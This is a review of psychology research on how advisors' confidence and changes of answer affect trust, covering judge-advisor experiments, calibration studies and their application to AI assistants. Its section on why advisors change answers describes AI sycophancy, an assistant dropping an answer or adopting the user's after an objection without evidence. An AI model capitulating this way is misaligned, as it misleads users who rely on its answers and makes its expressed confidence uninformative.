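# How an advisor's confidence and changes of answer affect trust, in people and in AI assistants

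## How advice-taking is studied and measured

Advice taking is the use of another person's opinion in a judgment that one still makes oneself. People seek advice about purchases, money, illness and the law, usually because they do not know the answer, which also means they can seldom check the advice. They rely instead on cues such as how sure the advisor sounds and whether the answer stays the same under questioning. Psychologists call the habit of treating the surer advisor as the better informed one the confidence heuristic. People who ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT can use the same cues.

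The standard experiment on advice cannot directly show what people believe after an advisor gives way to an objection, because its advisors never hear one. What people should believe depends on when the advisor tends to give way. Suppose someone asks a colleague whether Rome or New York is farther north. The colleague correctly answers Rome, the asker says "I don't think so" without giving a reason, and the colleague then says it's probably New York. If the colleague gives way to anyone who objects, the change of answer is no evidence about latitude, and Rome is as likely as before. If the colleague gives way mainly when guessing, the change is a reason for some doubt.

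### The judge–advisor system

Most of this research uses a set-up from Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, Sniezek and Buckley thought that existing work had overlooked advice, because studies of group decisions dealt with equals who settle on an answer together, and studies of individual decisions left out other people. In a judge–advisor system, the roles are unequal. One person, the judge, first answers without help. The judge then receives advice from one or more advisors and alone gives the final answer, which may be the first answer, the advice, or something in between.

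Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) followed the usual procedure in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*. They asked students to estimate the airline distance in kilometres between pairs of European capitals. On each trial, the student (the judge) gave an estimate and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. In the conditions with advice, the student then saw the estimate of an earlier participant (the advisor), but the two never talked. The student then entered a final estimate and a new confidence rating. Students first completed ten practice trials without advice, then 20 trials of this kind.

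Advisors in these experiments typically cannot respond to the judge, because their advice is fixed in advance. This lets an experimenter vary one property of the advice, such as accuracy, and hold the rest constant. Treffenstädt notes that in many experiments the advisor is just a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier study. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* adds that most of these opinions were not originally given as advice. Even experimenters who recruited live advisors passed their written advice to the judges and allowed no further contact. In 2017 Treffenstädt knew of no study but his own in which an advisor could react to what the judge did. The classic design therefore allows only the judge to revise, whereas in the exchange about Rome the advisor revised and the person taking advice held firm.

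### Weight of advice and the switch rate

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who first says 100, receives advice of 200 and finishes at 130 has moved 30 of the 100 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 means the judge settled halfway between the two numbers, and 1 means the judge adopted the advice. Weights can also fall outside this range, as when a judge responds to the same advice by moving down to 90 and scores −0.1. Researchers commonly reset such values to 0 or 1, which hides the cases in which advice moved a judge in the opposite direction.

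When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula's denominator is zero and researchers discard the trial. But agreement can still affect the judge. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which judges often kept their estimate when the advice was close to it, but became more confident in it. Judges also gave less weight to very near and very distant advice than to advice in between, so two advisors can receive different weights just because one's answer was closer to the judge's.

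Weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the judge's first estimate, which matters a good deal when an advisor yields. Suppose the judge estimates 100, the advisor says 200, the judge objects, and the advisor retreats to 100. To measure how the retreat affected the advisor's influence, an experimenter has to look at how much the judge uses the advisor's advice on the next question.

When questions have yes/no answers, researchers can't measure how far a judge moves toward the advice. According to Treffenstädt, the common substitute is the proportion of decisions in which the judge's final answer matches the advice, but that figure includes every trial on which the two agreed from the start. The switch rate excludes those trials and measures how often a judge who first disagreed with the advisor changed to the advisor's answer. If a judge answers 40 questions, disagrees with the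 advisor at first on ten, and switches on four of those, 34 of the 40 final answers match the advice (85%), while the switch rate is 40%. Both measures are coarse when there are few questions, which is one reason researchers prefer numerical tasks.

The same average weight on advice can result from different behaviour. If three judges in ten adopt the advice outright and seven ignore it, the mean weight is 0.3, the same as if all ten had moved three tenths of the way towards it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues reanalysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge–advisor studies with a model that separates declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare, but the studies differed widely, and in some of them judges declined advice more often than they compromised. A fall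 in mean weight after an advisor changes their answer could therefore occur because all judges give the advice slightly less weight or because a few start ignoring it.

### Egocentric discounting

Judge–advisor studies typically find that people give advice a mean weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Whether that is too low depends on how accurate the advisor is compared with the person receiving the advice. Egocentric discounting means giving one's own first estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants, so identifying it requires comparing the accuracy of both.

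The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the judge (the person receiving it) and the advisor are. Assume that their errors are independent and that neither systematically estimates too high or too low. Let J be the judge's average squared error and A the advisor's. A final estimate that puts weight w on the advice has an average squared error of (1 − w)²J + w²A, which is smallest when w = J / (J + A). If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the judge's squared error. A weight of 0.3 reduces it to 0.58 of its original value, so discounting an equally accurate advisor adds fairly little error. Discounting a more accurate advisor adds more. If J is four times A, the best weight of 0.8 reduces the squared error to a fifth of J, whereas a weight of 0.3 leaves just over half.

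Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, also found in the laboratory that people give advice too little weight. In two experiments, a total of 89 participants judged the direction of a cloud of moving dots, saw an artificial advisor's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Each participant worked with seven advisors in turn. In the first experiment, the advisors were on average as accurate as the participants, so participants should have given the advice a mean weight of 0.5, but they gave it 0.36. The advice still raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%. The researchers also used a Bayesian model to compute the best answer each participant could have given on each trial with the available information. Participants fell 12 percentage points short of the model when the advisor was more accurate than they were.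 When the advisor was less accurate, they fell about one point short, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand how accurate they and the advisor were, but participants still underweighted the advice. Not knowing the advisor's accuracy therefore does not fully explain the underweighting, at least in a dot task with advisors that participants knew were software.

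Researchers have proposed several causes of advice discounting, which can operate together. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring, in which the judge adjusts too little from a first number, and unequal access to reasons, since judges know why they gave their own answer but not why the advisor gave another. Treffenstädt adds judges' belief that their own opinion is superior, and reports that studies able to compare the explanations have favoured this belief and unequal access to reasons over anchoring. According to *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, the judge's confidence in the first answer and lack of trust in the advice jointly predict how much the judge discounts it. Discounting does more harm when more people offer an opinion, because judges give all the other opinions together about the same weight almost regardless of their number (Yaniv, 2012).

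Discounting makes the objection in the exchange about Rome hard to interpret. A person who says "I don't think so" without giving a reason may know something or may simply be overrating a first guess, and the advisor cannot tell which.

### What researchers measure when they measure trust

Researchers use quite different measurements to conclude that people "trust" one advisor more than another. Some ask participants to rate an advisor's credibility, meaning how knowledgeable, reliable or honest the advisor seems. Others ask how much participants like the advisor. In some experiments, the judge chooses which of two advisors to hear on the next question, which shows a preference without a rating scale. Researchers also measure how much weight the judge gives to the advisor's next piece of advice, which shows the advisor's influence on an actual answer.

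The four measures may not move together. Someone may find a colleague who backed down pleasant and considerate but take the next question to somebody else. If there is no other colleague to ask, they may return to the same one but listen less. Weight also doesn't measure belief alone. Treffenstädt cites a suggestion by the psychologists Harvey and Fischer that judges move a small distance towards advice as a courtesy, so that the advisor will remain willing to help.

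In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated an AI advisor more highly than a human one, but their behaviour did not differ significantly. Participants decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They rated the AI advisor as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human one, by about 0.9 of a standard deviation on each scale. Average donations were £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice, with no significant difference between any two groups.

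The trust ratings may still have been meaningful. When the advisors named a sum, the AI and the humans suggested nearly the same amount, about £36, which was only about £6 more than people gave without advice, so heavier reliance on the AI would have changed donations very little. The experiment shows only that a large gap in rated trust can exist without a visible gap in what people do.

Who gives the rating also matters. The person who raised the objection has a stake in the exchange, because they win the point when the advisor backs down. An onlooker reading the same exchange has no such stake. Low ratings from onlookers are therefore weak evidence of how the objector would rate the advisor, since the objector may be pleased.

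### Why an advisor changes an answer

A revision is any change of advice, whatever its cause, but the cause affects what the change implies about the answer. An advisor may revise because of new evidence, as when a colleague checks a map and changes an answer to fit it. An advisor may also go over the same facts again and notice a slip. A revision is a self-correction if the first answer was wrong and the advisor withdraws it unprompted. Capitulation is changing an answer because someone objected, without new evidence or a valid argument. Steadfastness is the opposite, keeping an answer when someone challenges it. Both terms apply whether or not the answer is correct, so an advisor can capitulate to someone who happens to be right or be steadfast in error.

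An objection may prompt an advisor to check the answer again and find a real mistake. To a listener, who sees only an answer, an objection and a different answer, this can look just like giving in. An advisor also has grounds to become less sure when an equally accurate person disagrees without giving a reason, because by the arithmetic above that person's estimate still deserves half the weight. But on a numerical question, dropping one's own answer altogether means giving the objector's estimate a weight of 1, which is right only if one's own estimate adds nothing to it.

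In AI assistants, capitulation is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to fit answers to the user's views even when that makes them less accurate. An assistant capitulates when it withdraws its answer or adopts the user's after the user objects without evidence or argument. Sycophancy also includes cases without a reversal, such as when an assistant endorses an opinion the user stated at the outset. The loss of accuracy is hard to measure with a questionnaire. Maier and colleagues measured perceived sycophancy by asking whether the advice matched the participant's initial opinion and whether the advisor reassured or disagreed with them. Those items measure agreement, and a question such as how much to give to charity, unlike a factual question, has no correct answer against which to check accuracy. A user whose assistant capitulates on a factual question has also seen both answers, and so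 has more to judge the assistant by than a user whose assistant agreed from the start.

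## Why confident advice gets more weight

The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident advisor is better informed, and it can be reasonable. Suppose half of all advisors are able, and that able advisors sound sure on 80% of questions while the rest sound sure on 40%. If an unfamiliar advisor sounds sure when answering a question, the chance that the advisor is able rises from a half to two thirds, because able advisors sound sure twice as often as the others. If the weaker advisors learn to sound sure on 80% of questions too, the chance stays at a half, and sounding sure is no longer evidence of ability.

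Confidence also helps a judge decide which of an advisor's answers to accept. Suppose a judge gets 70% of a set of yes/no questions right. An advisor feels sure about half of the questions and gets 80% of those right, but only 50% of the rest, which makes 65% overall. The advisor is less accurate than the judge but can still help. If the judge does equally well on both halves, adopts the advisor's sure answers and otherwise keeps their own, the judge gets 75% right. If the advisor instead sounds sure about everything, a judge who believes this adopts every answer and falls to 65%, worse than with no advice. A judge who doesn't believe it ignores the advisor and returns to 70%, and the advisor loses influence even on the questions where the advice was good.

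### When honest confidence can last

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 as a model in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) summarise the model in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. Two people each choose from the same options, and each has private information, but one person's information is better. The same option is best for both, and both lose if they fail to agree. Thomas and McFadyen assumed that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners find more confident answers more persuasive. They showed that under these assumptions the pair can settle on the best option without either person explaining their reasons.

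Honest confidence can persist in this setting because nobody gains from faking it. If the less informed person bluffs and wins the argument, both people end up with a worse option. Pulford and colleagues contrast this with a used-car dealer who confidently promises a customer that a car will last five more years. The dealer may well know more about the car than the customer, but would gain from making the same promise about a bad car. A customer who understands this has no reason to treat the dealer's confidence as evidence.

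People seem to take an advisor's interests into account. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) describes an experiment by Watson and Morgan in which advisor and judge either cooperated or competed. Judges took much less advice when competing, and were right to, since competing advisors were more likely to mislead them. Many real advisors have interests that only partly match their client's. A financial advisor wants the client to do well but also wants to be hired, and so has a reason to sound surer than the facts allow. The chance that the client will later find out how the advice turned out limits this exaggeration.

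The model also assumes that most people match their confidence to their information even when nobody is checking. Thomas and McFadyen called this a social norm, but Pulford and colleagues suggest that it may be automatic or even instinctive. If it is automatic, confidence is harder to fake because bluffing takes effort. The heuristic should also matter most when reasons are hard to put into words, as when two people compare a face with a photograph. When an answer can be demonstrated, someone who can show why it is right may persuade others without sounding confident, for example by using a map to settle whether Rome is north of New York.

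### Preferring the overconfident advisor

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested whether people prefer confidence to calibration, the match between how sure an advisor is and how often the advisor is right. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident, giving probabilities too far from 50%. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor.

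Preferring the more extreme advisor can hurt an investor. Suppose that 65% of a group of stocks rise, and that a moderate advisor gives each stock a 65% chance of rising while an extreme advisor gives each a 90% chance. Both advisors expect every stock to rise, so both pick the right direction 65% of the time. But the extreme advisor's probabilities are less accurate. If a rise counts as 1 and a fall as 0, their average squared error is 0.29, compared with 0.23 for the moderate advisor's. An investor who believes the 90% figure will put too much money into each stock.

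Price and Stone also asked about the beliefs behind the preference. In their second and third experiments, the advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought the advisors were. In the third, it also affected how many times students thought each advisor had picked the right direction. Both beliefs were related to which advisor students preferred. This fits the idea that people infer ability from confidence, and is harder to explain if people just enjoy hearing definite answers. However, the advisors were fictional, and Pulford and colleagues note that research of this kind has typically used imaginary scenarios with no money at stake. The experiments measured students' impressions and preferences, not how much weight they would have given the advice in their own decisions.

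Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) studied decisions in a judge–advisor system with expert advisors. They compared five factors that might affect whether the judge's final answer matched the advice: the judge's trust in the advisor, the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, any earlier relationship between the two, and whether the judge could set the advisor's pay. Trust and confidence both correlated with matching. When the researchers put all five factors into a stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction, only the advisor's confidence remained.

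That result is weaker evidence for the heuristic than it appears. Judges may trust confident advisors more, and when two factors overlap like this, a stepwise regression can drop one even if both have an effect. Matching also includes cases where the judge already agreed with the advisor, which the switch rate leaves out. If an easy question made the advisor confident and the judge right, their answers would match even if the advisor had no influence. Still, the advisor's accuracy did not predict matching once confidence was in the analysis. Judges often have no way to observe accuracy, though they can hear an advisor's confidence.

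Judges who know more about the advisor seem to rely less on confidence. In *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, Bonaccio varied four things for each participant: the advisor's expertise, confidence and intentions, and whether other advisors were available. Expertise and intentions had the largest estimated effects on participants' reactions to the advice. They also mattered most in a second study, in which some of the information was missing, and participants reacted worst to advice when they lacked information about expertise or intentions. The inference account predicts this, because it holds that judges use confidence to estimate ability when they can't see ability directly, and use the advisor's intentions to assess whether the confidence is likely to be honest.

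### From knowledge to confidence to persuasion

Experiments with fictional advisors test whether listeners follow confidence, but not whether better-informed people express more of it. The heuristic leads to good decisions only if they do. Pulford and colleagues tested both questions in three experiments, in which each member of a pair acted as both advisor and judge and gave their own final answer.

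In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a criminal out of nine photographs. Each student had a facial composite, the kind of picture police build from a witness's description, and neither could see the other's. On the key trials, one composite closely resembled the criminal and the other did not strongly resemble any of the nine faces. The pair talked for up to two minutes, and then each student recorded an answer. Each earned 40p if both chose the criminal, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

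After the discussion, students with the good composite rated their confidence at 70 out of 100 on average, and those with the poor one at 57. Pairs agreed on the criminal in 61% of trials, agreed on someone else in 32%, and disagreed in 7%. Students with a poor composite chose the criminal 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner, compared with 7% for people in a pilot study who worked alone with a poor composite.

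The second experiment replaced faces with simple shapes, because the students had spent much of their two minutes on ears and earrings. Another 82 students, working in pairs, judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. They didn't know that one partner's target was clearly closer to one of the shapes and the other's was midway between the two. The pairs now agreed on the better-informed partner's shape in 86% of trials and on the other shape in 8%.

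Pulford and colleagues describe this as a much larger effect, but two people choosing between two options will often agree without persuading each other. In the pilot study for the shapes, people working alone chose the right one 90.5% of the time with good information and 53% with poor information. If one person with good information and one with poor information chose separately, both would be right about 48% of the time. The same calculation gives about 5% for the faces. Conversation therefore raised agreement on the right answer by roughly 38 percentage points for shapes and 56 for faces.

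In the third experiment, 78 students did the shape task, either face to face or through an instant-messaging program. The researchers expected the messaging pairs to do worse because they couldn't hear or see each other. They found no significant difference, and across both groups the better-informed partner prevailed in 85% of trials. Evidently, people can tell which partner is better informed without hearing or seeing each other. But the sample was only large enough to detect a large effect, so talking in person may still help a little.

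Many of the messaging pairs never discussed confidence explicitly, but the better-informed student suggested an answer first in 73% of trials. Students who went first more often also got their way more often, with a correlation of about 0.4, whether their information was good or poor. Speed therefore seems to work as a sign of confidence, and it can mislead in the same way. When students had poor information, those who rated themselves as more dominant and less open to experience got their way more often.

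The experiments are good evidence that knowledge spreads within a pair whose interests coincide, but weaker evidence that confidence is the cause. Pulford and colleagues varied how good each student's information was, not how confident the student sounded, and a student with a good composite could also describe it in more convincing detail. Some students may also have agreed with a choice they doubted because going along with it could still earn them 20p, while holding out would earn them nothing.

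### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

If people infer ability from confidence, an honest advisor may be at a disadvantage when the answer is uncertain. People might prefer a forecaster who says a team will win to one who gives it a 57% chance. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) tested this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, a set of 11 studies with 4,806 participants. They separated how sure the advisor sounds from how certain the advice is, since the two usually go together.

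In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. For each game they saw advice that the researchers had based on well-calibrated betting markets. Some advisors began with "I am not sure, but I think" and others did not. Separately, some advice stated a definite outcome, such as a win for the Chicago Cubs, and some gave a probability or a range of scores. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

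Participants gave clearly lower ratings to advisors who said they were not sure, as the confidence heuristic predicts, but they did not give lower ratings to uncertain advice, such as a probability or a range. They rated a prediction that the Cubs had a 57% chance of winning more favourably than a prediction that the Cubs would win, and they rated ranges no worse than definite numbers. They were also no less likely to follow the uncertain advice in their own predictions.

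In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisors. According to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an author who makes population projections for local councils, most participants preferred an advisor who gave approximate probabilities to one who made definite predictions. When the advisor who gave probabilities came second, 82.4% chose that advisor, and 83.8% did when that advisor came first.

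The likely explanation is that listeners infer different things about an advisor's knowledge from "I am not sure" and "a 57% chance". Someone who knows nothing about baseball can honestly say "I am not sure", but giving 57% suggests that the advisor has looked at the teams and knows roughly how evenly matched they are. A flat prediction may suggest less knowledge, since everyone who follows sport knows that favourites sometimes lose. If so, people in both lines of research give more weight to advice that shows signs of knowledge, and they prefer definite advice, as the confidence heuristic predicts, except where it isn't such a sign.

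The difference between doubt about oneself and doubt about the world explains most of the results, but not all of them. Participants rated advisors who said "I am X% confident" the same as those who made definite predictions, although that phrase also describes the advisor's own state of mind, as "I am not sure" does. They marked advisors down for saying that a team would "probably" win, but not for saying that it was "more likely" to win. "Probably" may sound like a hedge from someone who hasn't worked out the odds.

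Price and Stone's finding that students preferred the overconfident advisor does not necessarily conflict with Gaertig and Simmons's results. Both of Price and Stone's advisors gave probabilities, one moderate and the other extreme, so neither offered false certainty. In a laboratory study, Gaertig and Simmons also found that people's preference for uncertain over certain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher. People seem to like advisors who give probabilities, especially high ones. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. Their results support this for an advisor tempted to present a 57% chance as certain, but one tempted to present it as 80% may still gain, at least until the client can compare the forecasts with what happened.

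The 2018 studies mostly measured how people rated and chose advisors. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested whether people use uncertain advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants first made a numerical prediction, usually about a sports game, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or, in two of the studies, from a human advisor. In half the conditions, the forecast gave only a best guess, such as a combined score of 45 points in a football game. In the other half, it also gave an interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In most studies participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the forecast, and in two the researchers measured the weight of advice.

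In all but one of the studies, participants were at least slightly more likely to follow the forecast when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The effect did not depend on whether the interval was wide or narrow, the advice was good or bad, or participants knew the advisor's past performance. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval helps people check their own guesses. Someone who predicted 70 points and sees a range of 30 to 60 learns that the advisor considers 70 unlikely, which a forecast of 45 alone would not have told them. An interval can therefore increase an advisor's influence by making people less confident in their own guesses, without making the advisor seem more competent.

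These studies used intervals the researchers calculated from past data, betting odds or published models. An advisor who makes up an interval on the spot may make it far too narrow, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Experts who voice doubt

One well-known result appears to contradict the heuristic directly. In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (2010), Karmarkar and Tormala reported three experiments, one using a restaurant recommendation, in which non-experts gained influence by expressing certainty, while experts gained it by expressing doubt. They attributed this to surprise, arguing that people expect experts to be sure and amateurs to be hesitant, and pay more attention to a message when the speaker doesn't fit that expectation.

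Løhre and colleagues (2024) repeated the restaurant experiment with 1,018 participants, after committing to their methods in advance, and found the opposite of the original result for the expert. Certainty made the expert's recommendation more persuasive, by 0.28 of a standard deviation. For the non-expert, the effect was 0.10 and not statistically significant. Across both, certainty increased persuasion by 0.18 of a standard deviation, a small effect. Giving a reason for the certainty or doubt did not change the pattern in the way the researchers had predicted.

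The idea that experts gain influence by sounding unsure now has little support, although a single large replication of one experiment doesn't show that doubt never helps them. Gaertig and Simmons's results don't support the idea either, because their advisors lost credibility when they said they were unsure and kept it when they gave odds. A doctor who tells a patient they have a 70% chance of recovery is giving odds, which is quite different from saying "I'm not sure, but I think you'll recover".

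Some listeners may see moderate confidence as a sign of expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, though the difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Reflective people may be considering how sure anyone could reasonably be. Yet Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a greater need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) more strongly preferred the extreme advisor. Both findings can be right, because enjoying thought and questioning a first impression are different traits, but they leave it unclear which listeners are least likely to be misled by an overconfident advisor.

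Another possible explanation is that people react to how well the advice fits the kind of uncertainty involved. Rude (2023) raised this in a conference talk, noting that people intuitively distinguish uncertainty about knowable facts, such as the height of a mountain, from uncertainty about chance events, such as tomorrow's game. An expert who gives a wide range for the mountain's height may look ignorant, while a range for the game looks reasonable. Woo's experiments offer only weak support for the part of this idea about wording, since across five of them people paid limited attention to whether an advisor's language suited the kind of uncertainty.

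Woo found that people compare an advisor's confidence with other information. In three further experiments, participants could see whether the evidence was clear or ambiguous. When it was ambiguous and the advisor was highly confident, participants tended to become surer of their answer if the advisor agreed and less sure if the advisor disagreed. When the evidence was clear and the advisor was uncertain, participants often became less sure even though the advisor agreed with them. This happened most consistently when they had been much more confident than an expert advisor. An expert's hesitation can thus make people doubt themselves even if their opinion of the expert doesn't change.

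### Confidence wording in AI assistants

The experiments on people give some reason to expect the same habits with AI assistants. An assistant's answers usually arrive as text, and the pairs who exchanged text messages did about as well as those who talked in person. When a user asks an open question, the assistant also suggests the first answer, and it answers quickly even when the question is hard. People with poor information tend to hesitate, so a person's quick answer is some evidence of knowledge. A user who reads an assistant's quick answer the same way would be relying on a cue that may not indicate knowledge.

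*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine built on a language model, the kind of software behind assistants such as ChatGPT. When the system prefaced its answers with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants reported less confidence in it, agreed with its answers less often, and answered more accurately themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that their accuracy improved because they adopted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still adopted some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

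This resembles the difference Gaertig and Simmons found between an unsure advisor and uncertain advice, and it suggests that users respond to first-person doubt from software much as they do to doubt from a person. The comparison is only partial, because a significant effect of one wording and a non-significant effect of the other do not establish that the two wordings differ, and because "It's not clear" gives the user no odds. The statistical models in Gaertig and Simmons's later studies did give odds, and people followed their advice slightly more as a result. Football models differ from conversational assistants, but the result at least shows that software can express uncertainty without losing influence.

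The accuracy gain in Kim and colleagues' experiment also shows why lower trust isn't always bad. If an assistant expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong, users benefit from relying on it less at those moments. If it expresses doubt about every answer, they will also reject correct ones, and its doubt will be no more informative than constant confidence.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) examines how well people can tell when an assistant is likely to be right. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which researchers can use to measure its internal confidence, but users normally see only the answer and an explanation. Steyvers and colleagues showed people the models' explanations and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence and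 with whether the answers were correct.

People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People therefore treat length as another sign of knowledge, and an assistant can easily produce it. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

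The models in these experiments are several generations old, and newer ones may be more accurate or express doubt differently, so the size of the gap may have changed. The effect of length is less likely to disappear because it depends on readers rather than models. The improvement from rewriting is also relevant to Thomas and McFadyen's condition for the confidence heuristic, that people express confidence in proportion to what they know. The default explanations didn't convey the model's internal confidence, but once the rewritten ones did, readers could use expressed confidence well. Rewording can't help when the internal confidence is itself mistaken, because the assistant will then accurately report how sure it is of a wrong answer.

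## What happens when a confident advisor proves wrong

The confidence heuristic describes how people judge an advisor whose record they don't know. According to the rival calibration account, people value confidence only while they believe the advisor sounds sure when right and unsure when wrong. A confident error weakens that belief, so it should reduce the advisor's credibility more than a hesitant error would.

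An ideal reasoner would respond the same way. Suppose half of all advisors are skilled and get 90% of their confident answers right, while the rest get only 50% of theirs right. If an advisor gives a confident answer that turns out to be wrong, the chance that the advisor is skilled falls from a half to a sixth. If both groups get half of their hesitant answers right, a wrong hesitant answer leaves that chance at a half.

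### Witnesses who were sure of something false

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested the account in two experiments in which college students judged fictional witnesses. In the second, as described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants heard two witnesses contradict each other about a car accident, one confidently and one hesitantly. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant witness more credible.

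Both witnesses made the same mistake, which was unrelated to the accident, so the error alone can't explain why participants changed their minds about which witness was more credible. The witnesses differed in how sure they had been. Participants apparently took the mistake as evidence of how reliable each witness's confidence was in general, including about the accident.

*The benefits of knowing what you know* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) reports two further experiments, in which participants chose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither the witnesses' confidence nor their accuracy was enough to explain the choices. The researchers concluded that credibility depends on whether witnesses were justified in their beliefs, which is a more forgiving standard than being right. For example, a witness who gives the wrong time because the station clock was slow had good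 reason to be confident, and listeners who know about the clock may not hold the error against them.

MacCoun and colleagues also proposed that people presume an advisor is well calibrated until they learn otherwise. On this view, a listener who knows nothing about the advisor's record will rely on the advisor's confidence, as the confidence heuristic predicts. The two accounts make different predictions only once the listener has evidence of how often the advisor is right.

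Judging whether an advisor's confidence matches their accuracy takes attention, because a listener has to remember what the advisor claimed, how sure they sounded and which claims turned out to be false. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, a set of four experiments, compared adults with children aged five and six. According to *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, participants heard two witnesses, each of whom was right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, while the other was confident only when right. Both witnesses then confidently stated more facts, and participants chose whom to believe. Adults chose the witness whose confidence had matched the facts, while children chose the one who had always been confident. Adults who had to do a second task at the same time made the same choice as the children.

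All these experiments measured whom people found credible or chose to believe. The participants had not asked the witnesses for advice and had no answer of their own to revise.

### When checking the advisor is free, impossible or costly

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, measured how credible participants found an advisor and how much the advice influenced their estimates. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $100. For each photograph, participants spread their confidence over ten-pound intervals, saw which interval a fictional advisor favoured, and then revised their estimate. The researchers told participants that the advisor had seen a full-body picture.

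Each participant had one advisor throughout. The advisor was either sure (95% confident on average) or unsure (30%). For the first five photographs, the advisor was either right every time or wrong every time, by two to four intervals, and participants learned each person's true weight after giving their final estimate. For the last five photographs, every advisor gave correct advice without stating their confidence, and participants no longer learned the true weights.

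When participants rated their advisor's credibility afterwards, confidence helped accurate advisors and hurt inaccurate ones. Accurate advisors averaged 4.00 when confident and 3.67 when unsure. Inaccurate advisors averaged 2.23 when confident and 2.84 when unsure.

On the last five photographs, participants gave a weight of 0.84 to advice from advisors who had been right and 0.54 to advice from those who had been wrong. The advisors' earlier confidence made no significant difference to these weights. Sah and colleagues found the same on the first five photographs, when the advisors were still stating their confidence. Participants therefore rated an overconfident advisor worse than an unsure advisor with the same poor record, but did not clearly give the overconfident advisor's advice less weight.

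Participants gave a weight of 0.54 to an advisor who had been wrong five times in a row, compared with a typical weight of about 0.3 in advice experiments. They had some reason to keep listening, since they believed the advisor had seen a better picture. The formula also ignored the direction in which participants changed their answers, so those who moved away from a distrusted advisor's answer raised the figure.

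The second study used the same task, with 377 people and five photographs, but varied how easily participants could check the advisor. Some participants learned after every photograph how far off the advisor had been, and some never found out. Others could buy this information in advance for one lottery ticket per photograph, when they could earn at most two tickets on each.

Participants who received free feedback behaved much as in the first study. They gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53, and confidence had no significant effect on these weights. They again gave their lowest credibility ratings to the advisor who was sure and wrong. Advisors who were accurate but unsure were also badly calibrated, but participants did not rate them significantly lower for it. Participants seem to have penalized overconfidence, not every mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

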